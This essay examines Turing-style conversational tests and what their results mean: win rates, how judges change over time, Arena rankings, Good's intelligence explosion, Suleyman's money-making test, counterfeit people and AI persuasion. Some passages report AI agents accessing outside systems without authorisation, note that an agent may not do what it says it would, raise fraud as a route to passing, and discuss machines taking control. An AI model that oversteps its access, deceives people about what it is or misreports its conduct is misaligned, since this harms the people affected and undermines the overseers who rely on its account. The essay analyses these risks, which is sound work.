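GPT-4.5's 73% win rate means that judges picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person, which isn't a higher level of ability. If OpenAI had turned it into a perfect copy of a typical participant, its win rate would have fallen to 50%. A model's win rate can therefore fall because it imitates people more accurately, or rise because it exaggerates human traits.

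Organisers can leave more room for improvement by making the test harder, for example with longer games or expert judges. Wellyanto and colleagues require the machine to imitate a particular person, which is much harder than passing as any human. Speech also left plenty of room for improvement in 2025, when Li and colleagues' listeners still recognised about 84% of the recordings that involved a machine. But each of these changes starts a new series of scores, and nobody can say whether 40% on the hard version is more or less impressive than 73% on the easy one.

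A simpler way to leave room for improvement is to test models without a persona prompt. GPT-4.5 won only 36% of games without one, so a newer model given the same basic prompt could still do better. We could then see whether models are getting better at working out for themselves what seems human, which is more interesting than another win with a persona prompt.

### The judges change too

People get better at spotting machines with practice. In the 2023 test, judges who knew more about language models or had played more games identified machines more accurately. *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026) reports a similar effect among middle-school pupils who voted on which player in a group game was an AI. Their odds of being right rose by about 21% with each round and were about 51% higher on the second day. A pupil with a 50% chance of being right on the first day would have had about a 60% chance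 on the second.

Judges may improve only slightly with practice. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), players listened to audio clips, said whether each was real or fake, and immediately learned whether they were right. Players in their first five rounds were right 67% of the time, compared with 71% for those who had played more than 15, and accuracy levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of this gain may have come from weaker players giving up, since only 136 of 1,768 were still playing by round 50.

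Judges' knowledge can also go out of date. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was the best clue for identifying them. GPT-5's answers weren't longer, but judges still relied on length and made little use of the clues that now worked, such as dense punctuation and a lack of typing errors. Frequent chatbot users had partly adapted, but only when their task was to find the machine's answer.

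In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen found that language was an even worse clue. When judges relied on it, most often by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, they were wrong more often than right. They did better when they looked for memories and personal tastes, or probed for known weaknesses of language models. The result could therefore change even if the model stayed the same, if judges stopped trusting colloquial Finnish.

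A win rate depends on both the machines and the judges, and both change over time. If machines win 50% of games in two successive years, perhaps neither the machines nor the judges have improved, or perhaps both have. Jones and Bergen expect results to change quickly as people's ideas of machines and of each other change.

Experimenters could separate changes in the judges from changes in the models by holding one constant. If they show old transcripts to new judges, any difference in accuracy must come from the judges. They could also retest an old model each year as a reference. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4.5, the highest scorer, so nobody outside the company can use it this way, but Meta released Llama-3.1-405B for anyone to download and keep. ELIZA is a poorer reference because people can learn to spot it without getting better at spotting language models.

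Software judges don't learn unless someone updates them, so their verdicts are easier to compare between years. Among the models that Hager and colleagues tried as judges, newer and larger ones usually did better, with some clear exceptions, so a model's performance as a judge may track progress better than its performance as a witness. Software judges don't yet work well for speech. The nine general-purpose models that Li and colleagues tried averaged only 45%, and several called most recordings human.

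### What has happened since GPT-4.5 passed?

Three other measures show much progress since March 2025, when Jones and Bergen first released GPT-4.5's result. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve every puzzle in it.

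| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Three-party win rate, with persona | 73% (GPT-4.5, 5 minutes) | 59% (GPT-5, 15 minutes) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| METR's time horizon | 1 hour (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, early 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

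Epoch's figures are from *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra. The 25-point rise is larger than the 16 or 17 points between GPT-4 and o1. The one-hour figure is from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an earlier correction had cut some recent models' values by up to 20%. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9% on the same day, using software with OpenAI-designed features for managing the model's memory of the game. The foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

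Because the two win rates come from games of different lengths, the drop between them doesn't show that AI got worse. GPT-4.5 had already scored too high for the test to measure further improvement, so the test couldn't have recorded the progress that the other three measures found, except perhaps in its version without a persona.

We can't tell from the comparison how well the newest models would pass as human, because hardly any seem to have taken the test. In Finland, ChatGPT 5.2 did about as well as a person, but nobody seems to have published a three-party result for GPT-6 Astra. It might win 90% of games, or it might have become so polished that judges catch it easily. Higher benchmark scores also don't show that a model has improved at everything people care about.

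Benchmarks also saturate. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost entirely unsolved to mostly solved in six months, and METR needs longer tasks. But benchmark makers can write harder tasks, and Epoch can put old and new benchmarks on one scale by using models tested on both. The human comparison in a conversational test can't be made harder in this way, because no person is more human than another.

### Arena

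People also judge conversations on Arena, a website that UC Berkeley researchers started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, but they pick the answer they prefer instead of trying to identify the human. A visitor types any question or request, two unnamed models reply side by side, and the visitor votes for one or declares a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use for ranking players in sports. It gives each AI model a rating *R* and assumes that only the difference between ratings matters:

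probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, the power of ten is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56 of the votes, or 64%. A gap of 200 points gives 76% and a gap of 400 gives 91%. The site's software finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

In principle, a rating formula solves two of the problems with win rates. A model that beats the current leader gets a higher rating, so the scale has no upper limit. The formula can also rank models that were never compared directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be 200 points above C and win 76% of votes against it. A chain of such comparisons can link a 2026 model to one from 2023.

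The links between models from different years are weaker than they look, because visitors in 2026 may ask different questions and expect better answers than visitors in 2023. The votes also have a ceiling on some questions. If someone asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and both models answer correctly, the vote can depend only on how they phrase the answer.

There is reasonable evidence that the votes are informative. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked experts to judge a sample of the same pairs. The experts agreed with the public 72% to 83% of the time, only a little less often than they agreed with each other (79% to 90%). This agreement doesn't show that either group was checking facts.

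Style affects the votes. *Does style matter?*, a 2024 analysis by Arena researchers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, added to the rating formula differences in length and in formatting, such as the number of headings, lists and bold words. The extra terms estimate how many votes a model gains by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers, so the remaining rating should reflect other qualities. Length had the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini, a small and wordy model, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

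Arena later made the adjusted ranking its default. The adjustment is an improvement, but it can't completely separate style from substance. Sometimes an answer is longer because it explains something the shorter one left out, and the adjustment then takes away credit the model deserved. It also doesn't correct for charm or flattery, which can't be measured by counting headings.

### Llama 4 and the "Leaderboard Illusion"

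In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second place on Arena. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people could not download. When Arena tested the public version, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests and changed its rules for companies.

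The episode shows how far conversational appeal can move a ranking. The two versions were closely related, but one wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. A reader who took the ranking as a measure of ability would have thought Meta had nearly caught up with the leaders.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's procedures favoured large companies. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. A company that does this can publish only the best score, which will be partly luck. Suppose 27 identical variants each get a rating with a typical error of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of votes against an identical model. Real variants differ, so a company can gain much more by choosing the one that voters like best.

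Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received about 30% between them. Companies can train on this data. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a set of questions taken from Arena rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A language model judged the answers, so we don't know how much the training would have improved the model's win rate with human voters.

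Arena's co-founder Ion Stoica told TechCrunch that the paper contained inaccuracies and questionable analysis. Arena said in a statement that any company could submit more models, and that it wasn't unfair if some chose to submit more than others. It also said that it had described its private testing publicly since March 2024, and that publishing scores for models nobody could use made no sense. However, it agreed to change how it chose which models to show voters.

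These replies don't address the statistical point. Letting everyone test 27 variants gives them all the same chance of a lucky score, but the published scores will still be too high. Collecting new votes after a model's release removes the luck, but the developer keeps the advantage of having learned what voters like.

Arena is still useful for learning which answers people prefer, and its rankings broadly agree with other measures. Mitropolsky and colleagues list the ranks of eight models on Arena and on an index of benchmark results from the company Artificial Analysis. The rank correlation between the two lists is 0.83, where 1 would mean the same order. The lists agree about the three weakest models but differ near the top, where people argue about the order. Grok 4.20, for example, is third on Arena and fifth on the index.

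### Should the Turing test be retired?

In October 2025, speakers met at the Royal Society in London to mark 75 years since Turing's paper. Paul Marks reports in Communications of the ACM that they agreed it was time to retire the test, mainly because people are easily fooled. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said Turing had "overestimated the intelligence of human beings". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the half-life of Turing's should be fairly short.

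Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, argued that Turing never expected people to take his paper so seriously. The paper describes seven different imitation games rather than a single official test. Turing's student Robin Gandy remembered him writing it quickly and with enjoyment, as propaganda for the new field. This is a good reason not to treat Turing's five minutes of questioning as a fixed standard, but a test's usefulness doesn't depend on how seriously its inventor took it.

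Dillon also said that language models make the test irrelevant because they only predict the most obvious next thing. Even if that were fair, it would be an objection to calling the models intelligent, and the test could still measure whether people can recognise them. Marcus had a more practical worry, that society is betting enormous sums on AGI being close, partly because language models arguably pass the test. Investors should stop reasoning that way, but they could do so without anyone abandoning the experiments.

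Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, had already proposed a replacement in his 2023 blog post *Beyond the Turing Test*. He argued that a yes-or-no answer no longer suited systems that could pass a bar exam and fail a simple puzzle. He wanted to ask whether an AI could hold down a job. Counting the workers it replaces would give an answer too late, so he suggested trial projects that take a skilled person hours or days. METR's time horizons are close to this idea. He admitted that trial projects are hard to design for work that consists mostly of dealing with other people.

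The best argument for keeping a conversational test, made by Jones and Bergen, is that judges can improvise. With a fixed benchmark, a model may have seen the questions in training or learned a shortcut that works only on questions of that kind.

However, this argument supports using human examiners and doesn't require the machine to pretend to be human. An examiner could question a machine openly for two hours, as in Turing's oral examination, and mark its answers. The machine would then lose no marks for knowing too much or spelling correctly. Examiners would still differ from year to year, but they could record their questions and ask older models the same ones.

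Machines have to pretend to be human if we want to test whether people can recognise them. Such a test should also capture changes in the judges, even though those changes make it a poor measure of AI alone. If it were run every year with ordinary people, the results would depend on both how well machines imitate humans and how well people detect them. Jones and Bergen quote the writer Brian Christian, who thought the year after machines first passed would be the one to watch, because people might learn to win again.

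### Machines imitating machines

In May 2026, Mitropolsky and colleagues proposed the generalised Turing test, which applies to anything that can exchange messages. Model A passes as model B if B, as the judge, correctly tells A from another copy of B no more than half the time, plus a small allowance. They write this as A ≥ B.

This could leave room to measure further progress, which the human version lacks. If a new model can imitate the old one but the old one can't imitate it, the new model ranks higher, and next year's model can rank higher still. The judges invent their own questions, so there is no fixed list for a model to memorise. Strong judges also do better when they can send more messages. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised Gemini 3.1 Pro's impersonation in 40% of games when it could send only one message, but in 90% with three or more.

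Ranking models this way requires that if A can pass as B and B can pass as C, then A can pass as C. With no allowance, this held just under 60% of the time among nine models. Chance may explain some of the failures, because two indistinguishable models will land on the wrong side of an exact 50% line about half the time. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore also gave each model a score, averaging how often it fooled others and how often it judged correctly:

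| Model | Fooling others | Judging | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 55% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 38% | 51% | 45% |

The overall scores have a rank correlation of 0.97 with Artificial Analysis's index, higher than Arena's, although nine models of very different strengths are fairly easy to rank. GPT-5.4 fooled nearly everyone but was only slightly better than chance at judging. Poor judging matters because a model that can't recognise its own copies will let anyone pass. Ministral kept accepting Gemini however many messages it could send.

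A model can also fail an imitation test for reasons unrelated to ability. Mitropolsky and colleagues imagine a model A trying to imitate a model B, whose copies all know a secret password that A could never guess, even if it were much cleverer. They suggest letting A question a copy of B first. After doing so, Gemini imitated Claude almost undetectably, but some other imitations got worse, perhaps because the imitators exaggerated what they had just seen.

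The password problem would be serious when comparing models from different years. A model from 2026 may have been trained on thousands of conversations with a model from 2024, while the older one can't have been trained on any with its successor. The newer model would then have an advantage even if it were no more capable. Someone would also have to keep the old models running. Nearly all of the nine models came out within about three months of each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test can measure progress over years.

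Mitropolsky and colleagues wonder whether models could train on the game itself, and *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) describes a way to try it. Either a student model or its teacher answers a question, and the teacher then judges which of them wrote the answer. The student earns a reward for being mistaken for the teacher. A program can check the answers, so the experimenters can see whether the student is learning to solve the questions or only to sound like its teacher.

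## Do conversational tests understate the stakes of advanced AI?

A Turing-style test compares a machine with an ordinary person, so it gives no credit for anything the machine does better than people or anything it could do outside the conversation. Some critics therefore think that such tests, and bets on them, make advanced AI look less important than it would be. They can mean at least three things:

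- AI may go far beyond human level, where the test stops.
- What an AI can do in the world matters more than how it talks.
- AI may change the world before it passes, or without ever passing.

These are claims about size, kind and timing, and one could be true while another was false. For example, if AI stalled just above human level, it could still do most office work without being asked to pose as a person.

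### Good's intelligence explosion

In a 1951 lecture, the year after he proposed his test, Turing said that machines would probably outstrip us soon after they started to think. He said they wouldn't die and could sharpen their minds by talking to each other. He thought we should expect them to take control eventually, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, turned this idea into an argument. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine soon. The argument itself takes only a few sentences, which the blog post *Good 1964* quotes in full:

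1. By definition, an ultraintelligent machine can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.
5. People would never need to invent anything else, as long as the machine was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

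The third step is plausible if people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, because a much better designer should be able to improve on their work. It could fail if their design was already close to the best possible. The fourth step also assumes that a machine able to design a better one would do so. Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

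A bigger gap lies between passing a conversational test and the start of Good's argument, which assumes a machine far above human level. A machine that passes for an ordinary person might be no cleverer than one. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers takes up Good's argument and distinguishes AI at human level from AI above it and AI far above it. A Turing-style test could at best show that a machine had reached human level, so someone who thinks a pass would soon lead to an intelligence explosion needs a separate reason to expect quick progress from there to far above human level.

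The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argued that we tend to imagine intelligence on too short a scale, with a village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. On a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees, the idiot and Einstein are almost in the same place, since all human brains have nearly the same design. An AI that climbed steadily up this longer scale would pass through the human range quickly, and there would be no reason to expect it to stop at the top of that range.

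History only partly supports this. A chess program beat a person in a tournament in 1967, but none beat the world champion in a match until 30 years later. The range of human ability may be narrow compared with everything that is possible and still take decades to cross. AI has crossed it much faster in some other areas. But the same language model may solve problems that defeat most mathematicians and be unable to work out how a teenager types, so a machine can be at different points on the scale for different tasks.

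### What Kurzweil expects after a pass

Kurzweil doesn't see human-level AI as the end point either. In his 2002 reply to Kapor, he wrote that the power of information technologies was doubling every year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in the ten years after a machine passed the test. He also expected the rate to increase, so that the next 30 years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the pace of 2002.

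Some people who expected an intelligence explosion thought Kurzweil made it sound tame. Yudkowsky (2002) made this complaint in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, posted to a mailing list two months after Kurzweil published the rules of the bet. Both men used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of machines more intelligent than people and what would follow. According to Yudkowsky, Kurzweil was describing the ordinary progress of technology, in which industry produces superhuman AI much as it had produced everything else and then carries on at the same pace.

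Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why AIs that thought a million times faster than people wouldn't speed up technology. Kurzweil answered that this was another reason to expect Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to stay on course. Yudkowsky thought it would be bizarre for chips to keep improving on the old schedule if the researchers designing them suddenly thought a million times faster.

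Yudkowsky also complained that Kurzweil only wanted to convince people that the Singularity would happen, and saw no role for anyone in making it happen sooner or turn out better. Yudkowsky didn't mention the wager, but his complaint applies to it too. A bet about whether a machine will pass by 2029 encourages people to argue about the date, and neither side wins anything for being right about what happens afterward. All bets on dates have this limitation, but they can still be useful.

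### Does AI research by AI compound?

Good's explosion needs more than machines that design better machines. The improvements also have to keep coming without getting much smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first AI to design its own successor makes it 10 points better on some scale of ability:

| Size of each improvement compared with the last | Total gain after 10 generations | Total gain after 50 generations |
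|---|---|---|
| Half as big | 20 points | 20 points |
| The same | 100 points | 500 points |
| 10% bigger | 159 points | 11,639 points |

In the first row, machines improve each other forever but never gain more than 20 points. The other two rows have the same machines doing the same kind of work, so we can't tell from Good's premises which row describes our situation.

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this online in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeps the results to itself and then suddenly comes to dominate most industries. He thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team showed an audience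 of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

Engelbart seemed the most likely candidate to take off, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, his team dispersed, and the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson explains that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AI minds to do better.

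Yudkowsky answered that it matters how quickly a competitor's output becomes one of its inputs. A computer mouse helps a researcher edit a document but doesn't make the researcher cleverer. If an AI improves an AI that does research, it has improved the researcher. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the point, and did not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

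Yudkowsky's distinction seems right, and the thousands of small insights Hanson describes are less of an obstacle if a company can run thousands of copies of its best researcher. But cleverer researchers may still have to wait for experiments to finish. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, research would go ten times faster, but it couldn't speed up further unless AI also shortened the last 10%.

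Epoch's index of AI ability rose faster in the 21 months after December 2024 than in the 21 months before. Compounding could explain this, but so could companies' much higher spending on computing. Faster progress with the same computers and staff would be better evidence of compounding.

The size argument doesn't depend on an explosion, though. In the middle row of the table, progress never accelerates and the machines still end up 500 points ahead. Hanson was arguing mainly against the idea that one small team could take over the world, and AI could go far beyond human level without that happening. So it's reasonable to believe that AI will continue past human level while doubting that the next stage will take weeks.

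People who agree that the stakes are enormous may still disagree about what they are. Good believed that people needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from Good's argument about an intelligence explosion but treat the explosion as a possible source of catastrophe. Passing a Turing-style test would not show which of them was right.

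### Suleyman's million dollars

In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a test of what an AI can do rather than what it can say. Someone gives the AI $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on an online retail platform within a few months. It would have to find out what people want to buy, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, write the advertisements and adjust its plans if sales were poor. Suleyman would allow some human help, for example with legal formalities such as opening a bank account.

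The test measures planning, persistence and dealing with people over months, none of which shows up in a five-minute chat. The AI would also have no reason to make spelling mistakes or pretend not to know the capital of Burkina Faso. Unlike an exam, the test has no fixed answers that could leak into the training data.

However, an AI could pass by luck. Anyone who puts $100,000 on three numbers at a European roulette table has about an 8% chance of ending up with $1.2 million. Suleyman's rules don't allow roulette, but ordering a warehouse full of a toy that may not become popular is a similar gamble. If a hundred AIs tried and eight succeeded, the eight would get a lot of publicity. A fair test would need many attempts with the same system, which gets expensive at $100,000 each.

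Failure would be hard to interpret too. Most people couldn't turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months either, so the test requires much more than ordinary human ability. It would also get harder as AI improved. Once thousands of capable AIs were selling on the same platform, they would compete away each other's profits, and a system that would have passed easily one year might fail the next without getting any worse.

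A more serious problem is that the quickest way for an AI to pass Suleyman's test might be fraud. Unlike the judges in a conversational game, the customers in his test haven't agreed to take part in a deception. An experimenter would have to record what the AI did as well as how much it earned, and the record of its actions would probably be more informative than whether it made a million dollars.

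### Change without a pass

An AI that designs medicines or trades shares doesn't need to make small talk or pose as a person. Kapor could therefore win his bet even if AI had already changed the world a great deal.

A system can also pass a conversational test before any transformation of the economy. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test in early 2025, and neither unemployment nor scientific discovery depended on the result. The first pass was therefore a poor indicator of when such a transformation would occur.

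Conversation is still some evidence of generality, because a narrow system could change one industry without being able to discuss any other. That evidence matters if the largest changes will come from general systems, although an examiner could test for generality without asking the machine to pretend to be human.

### Counterfeit people

Some harms from AI depend on its ability to pass as a person. Dennett had defended Turing's test, but in a 2023 magazine essay he argued that companies should not be allowed to release programs that pass for people to the public. He called such programs "counterfeit people" and compared them to counterfeit money. Forged banknotes harm the shopkeepers who accept them, and if enough circulate, people also stop trusting real notes. Likewise, if anyone you meet online could be a machine, you have less reason to believe or help the real people.

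Dennett wanted laws against making counterfeit people or passing them on, like those against counterfeit money, with companies and their executives held liable. He also wanted technical markings that would reveal counterfeit people. The comparison with money is imperfect because a central bank can build security features into every real note, and nobody can do the same for real people. Marking machines would be easier, although a fraudster running his own copy of a model could try to remove the mark.

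Jones and Bergen, who ran the successful three-party test, also worry about deception. UC San Diego quotes Jones as calling the Turing test "a game about lying for the models" and saying that they seem to be very good at it. Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, win votes or sell products.

A win rate is fairly direct evidence of how well a machine can hide what it is from a stranger, so here the test doesn't understate the stakes by measuring the wrong thing. But a win rate doesn't show how many bots somebody will run.

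### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on changing people's minds, which is different from deceiving them about what you are. The experiments included 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

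The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win prizes of up to £1,000. After they lost to the AI, 43 of them came back for eight hours of coaching. During the coaching, they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

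The first column of figures compares each group's effect with a chat about something unrelated to politics:

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
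| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last lead comes from a comparison within a single experiment, so the rows don't add up to quite the same total.)

On this one task, the human range does look narrow. A coached champion beat a random worker by five points, and the AI beat the champion by another four. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 275 persuaders separately, and none had a larger effect than the AI.

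The AI's advantage seems to come from how fast it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

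The AI was most persuasive when it made little attempt to write like a person. Participants rated the slower AI 7.5 points more humanlike on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less. In a Turing-style test, a witness that answered a judge's greeting with 294 words in under a second would lose immediately, so Jones and Bergen used a persona prompt to keep messages tiny and software to delay them. To pass, a machine has to give up the fast, long replies that made it better than champions at persuasion.

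A label saying "I am an AI" would help against counterfeit people, but it might not protect people much from persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work that found labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

The effect also extended to donations. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

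These results don't show that AI has unlimited power to persuade. In September 2026, the researchers recontacted participants in the first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on new donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is easier than changing your vote. The canvassers might also have done better in person, and none of the persuaders could paste in prepared text.

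A single conversation is probably the wrong unit for measuring persuasion, though. *Artificial Influence* (2023) lists reasons to expect machines to out-persuade people, including that they never get tired, cost less to run and can check in with someone as often as is useful. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in a career, and a company could run that many machine conversations at once. If small effects build up over repeated conversations, which nobody has yet tested in this way, the long-term figure matters less than how often people talk to the machine.

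Another worry is that machines will tailor their arguments to each person. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports conflicting evidence. One study found tailored messages significantly more persuasive, while another found only small effects.

### Would a conversational test have given warning?

On several occasions in 2026, AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) accessed outside computer systems without authorisation. Could people have learned from any conversational test that this might happen?

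A win rate in a conversational test could not show how dangerous a model was. Passing for a 19-year-old who likes video games and breaking into a computer are abilities that don't require each other. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, so a pass or a fail should barely have changed anyone's estimate of the risk.

An examiner who questioned a model openly might have learned a little more. Detailed answers about computer security would have shown that the model had some of the relevant knowledge. The examiner could also have asked what it would do if the easiest way to finish a task was to use a server it had no permission to enter. But a model that says it would stop and ask may not do so after six hours of work on a difficult task, so its answer is poor evidence of its conduct, which is the source of the risk.

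To get a proper warning, testers have to give an agent real tools, a goal and a chance to misbehave inside a system it can't escape, then check what it did without relying on its own account. Such a test is much more like Suleyman's than Turing's.

### A fault in the test or in how people read it?

Some critics think conversational tests instead make people overrate AI. At the Royal Society meeting in 2025, according to Communications of the ACM, Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. Yannis Ioannidis, president of the Association for Computing Machinery, said researchers worry less about very advanced AI than about users who want to believe whatever a system tells them.

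As examples of real harm, the speakers mentioned law firms that drafted briefs with models that invent things, and Marcus described an autonomous car that hit a jet at an airport because its training data covered avoiding only road vehicles. Neither harm required a machine to pass as human. But someone who has had a fluent conversation with a machine may trust its legal research more than they should, and a headline saying that a machine passed a conversational test could encourage that trust.

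Misreading a conversational test can lead someone both to overrate today's AI and to underrate what may come later. A lawyer who thinks a pass means human-level intelligence will trust the machine too much. If he then sees it cite a case that doesn't exist, he may decide that human-level intelligence is nothing to worry about. Dillon's reading would have prevented both mistakes. She said at the same meeting that a pass proves only that a machine can imitate some of a human's intellectual operations.

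Much of the complaint that conversational tests understate the stakes is therefore about how readers interpret them. Turing and Kurzweil both expected machines to go far past human level, and neither presented passing the test as the end of AI progress. A test of what a machine can do now doesn't understate the stakes by leaving out what may come later.

The test is partly at fault, because even a careful reader can't tell from the transcript which abilities the machine had to hide to pass as human. If a witness types five words at a time and claims not to know much about politics, the transcript won't show that the same model, writing freely, could change more minds than a world champion debater. To find that out, the experimenters would have to remove the persona and test the model again.
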